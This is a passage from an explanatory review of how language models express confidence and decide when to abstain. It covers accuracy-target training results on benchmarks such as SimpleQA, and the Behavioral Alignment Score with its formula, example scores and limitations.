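| Graduate-level science | 47.1% | 10.8 points | 7.2 points |
| AA-Omniscience | 20.0% | 26.5 points | 20.9 points |
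| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 8.3% | 37.2 points | 36.8 points |

The model was trained on maths problems and questions with source texts, and the method worked best on similar tests. Judging by the shortfall on SimpleQA, only about 9% of the answers the model chose to give there were right, hardly more than when it had to answer every question. It lost fewer points than the ordinary model because it answered less often, not because it picked the right questions to answer.

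He and colleagues say that errors on such questions mostly reflect missing knowledge, so confidence is less able to separate right answers from wrong ones. But a model that could tell it was right only 8% of the time would decline almost every question for most targets. The method therefore fails where restraint would help most. Pooling all the test questions hides this failure, because the pooled shortfall is only 0.1 points.

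The researchers also compared their method with the Brier reward combined with an outside threshold. When the two 30-billion-parameter models answered the same share of questions, they made about the same number of errors. Target training therefore gave better control over how often the model answered, but little or no improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones. The small model trained on targets stayed closer to them than the small model trained with the Brier reward, but it scored lower overall, partly because it withheld some useful answers. Target training also allowed finer control, since the model responded to one-point changes in the target, while the model with the Brier reward stated its confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points.

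Meeting an accuracy target on average doesn't guarantee good individual decisions. A model that is 95% likely to be right on half its answers and 55% likely on the rest has an average accuracy of 75%, which meets a 70% target. But under the penalty for that target, each answer with a 55% chance of being right loses half a point on average.

### Scoring confidence by the decisions it supports

Ordinary calibration error doesn't show how much harm a model's confidence would do. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose a measure called the Behavioral Alignment Score. It imagines users with every decision threshold t from 0 to 1, in equal numbers, who act on an answer when the model's confidence s is at least t, and it scores their results by the same rule. Averaging over all the users gives

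score for a right answer = s, and

score for a wrong answer = s + ln(1 − s).

A wrong answer scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%. If an answer given with confidence s has probability p of being right, its average score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest when s = p. Never acting on the model's answers scores 0, so users would do better to ignore a model whose average score is negative.

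A single model's score can vary greatly between domains. GPT-4o scored 0.70 on medical exams, −1.30 on SimpleQA and −5.06 on competition maths. Scores can also differ between models with similar calibration errors. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had calibration errors of 68.1% and 68.8% on SimpleQA, but scores of −2.97 and −1.26, because more of Llama's wrong answers had confidence near 100%.

Asking Llama for three candidate answers with probabilities, then taking the most likely one, raised its score from −2.97 to −0.25 with little change in accuracy. Recalibration on other SimpleQA questions raised it to 0.02. But Llama was right on only 19.4% of the questions, and assigning 19.4% confidence to every answer would also score 0.02. The correction stopped the model's confidence from misleading users but did little to show them which answers to trust.

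The measure's main weakness is how it treats near-certain errors. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) warns that a single one can dominate the score. A wrong answer with 100% confidence would score minus infinity, so researchers have to cap confidence, and the cap affects the result. The same error scores −3.62 with a cap of 99% and −5.91 with a cap of 99.9%.

Using the same formula as a training reward can also reduce accuracy. Tan and colleagues trained with the formula, which they call by a different name, and accuracy on one set of maths problems was 23% to 33%, compared with 39% to 53% after training for correctness alone. Accuracy on their other question sets changed much less.

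The score assumes that users act on the model's confidence, so it doesn't measure what the model itself does. A model could state honest confidence, score well, and still answer every question whatever the penalty, much as the models tested by Wang and colleagues did. To detect this, researchers would have to score the model's own decisions at several penalties, separately in each domain.
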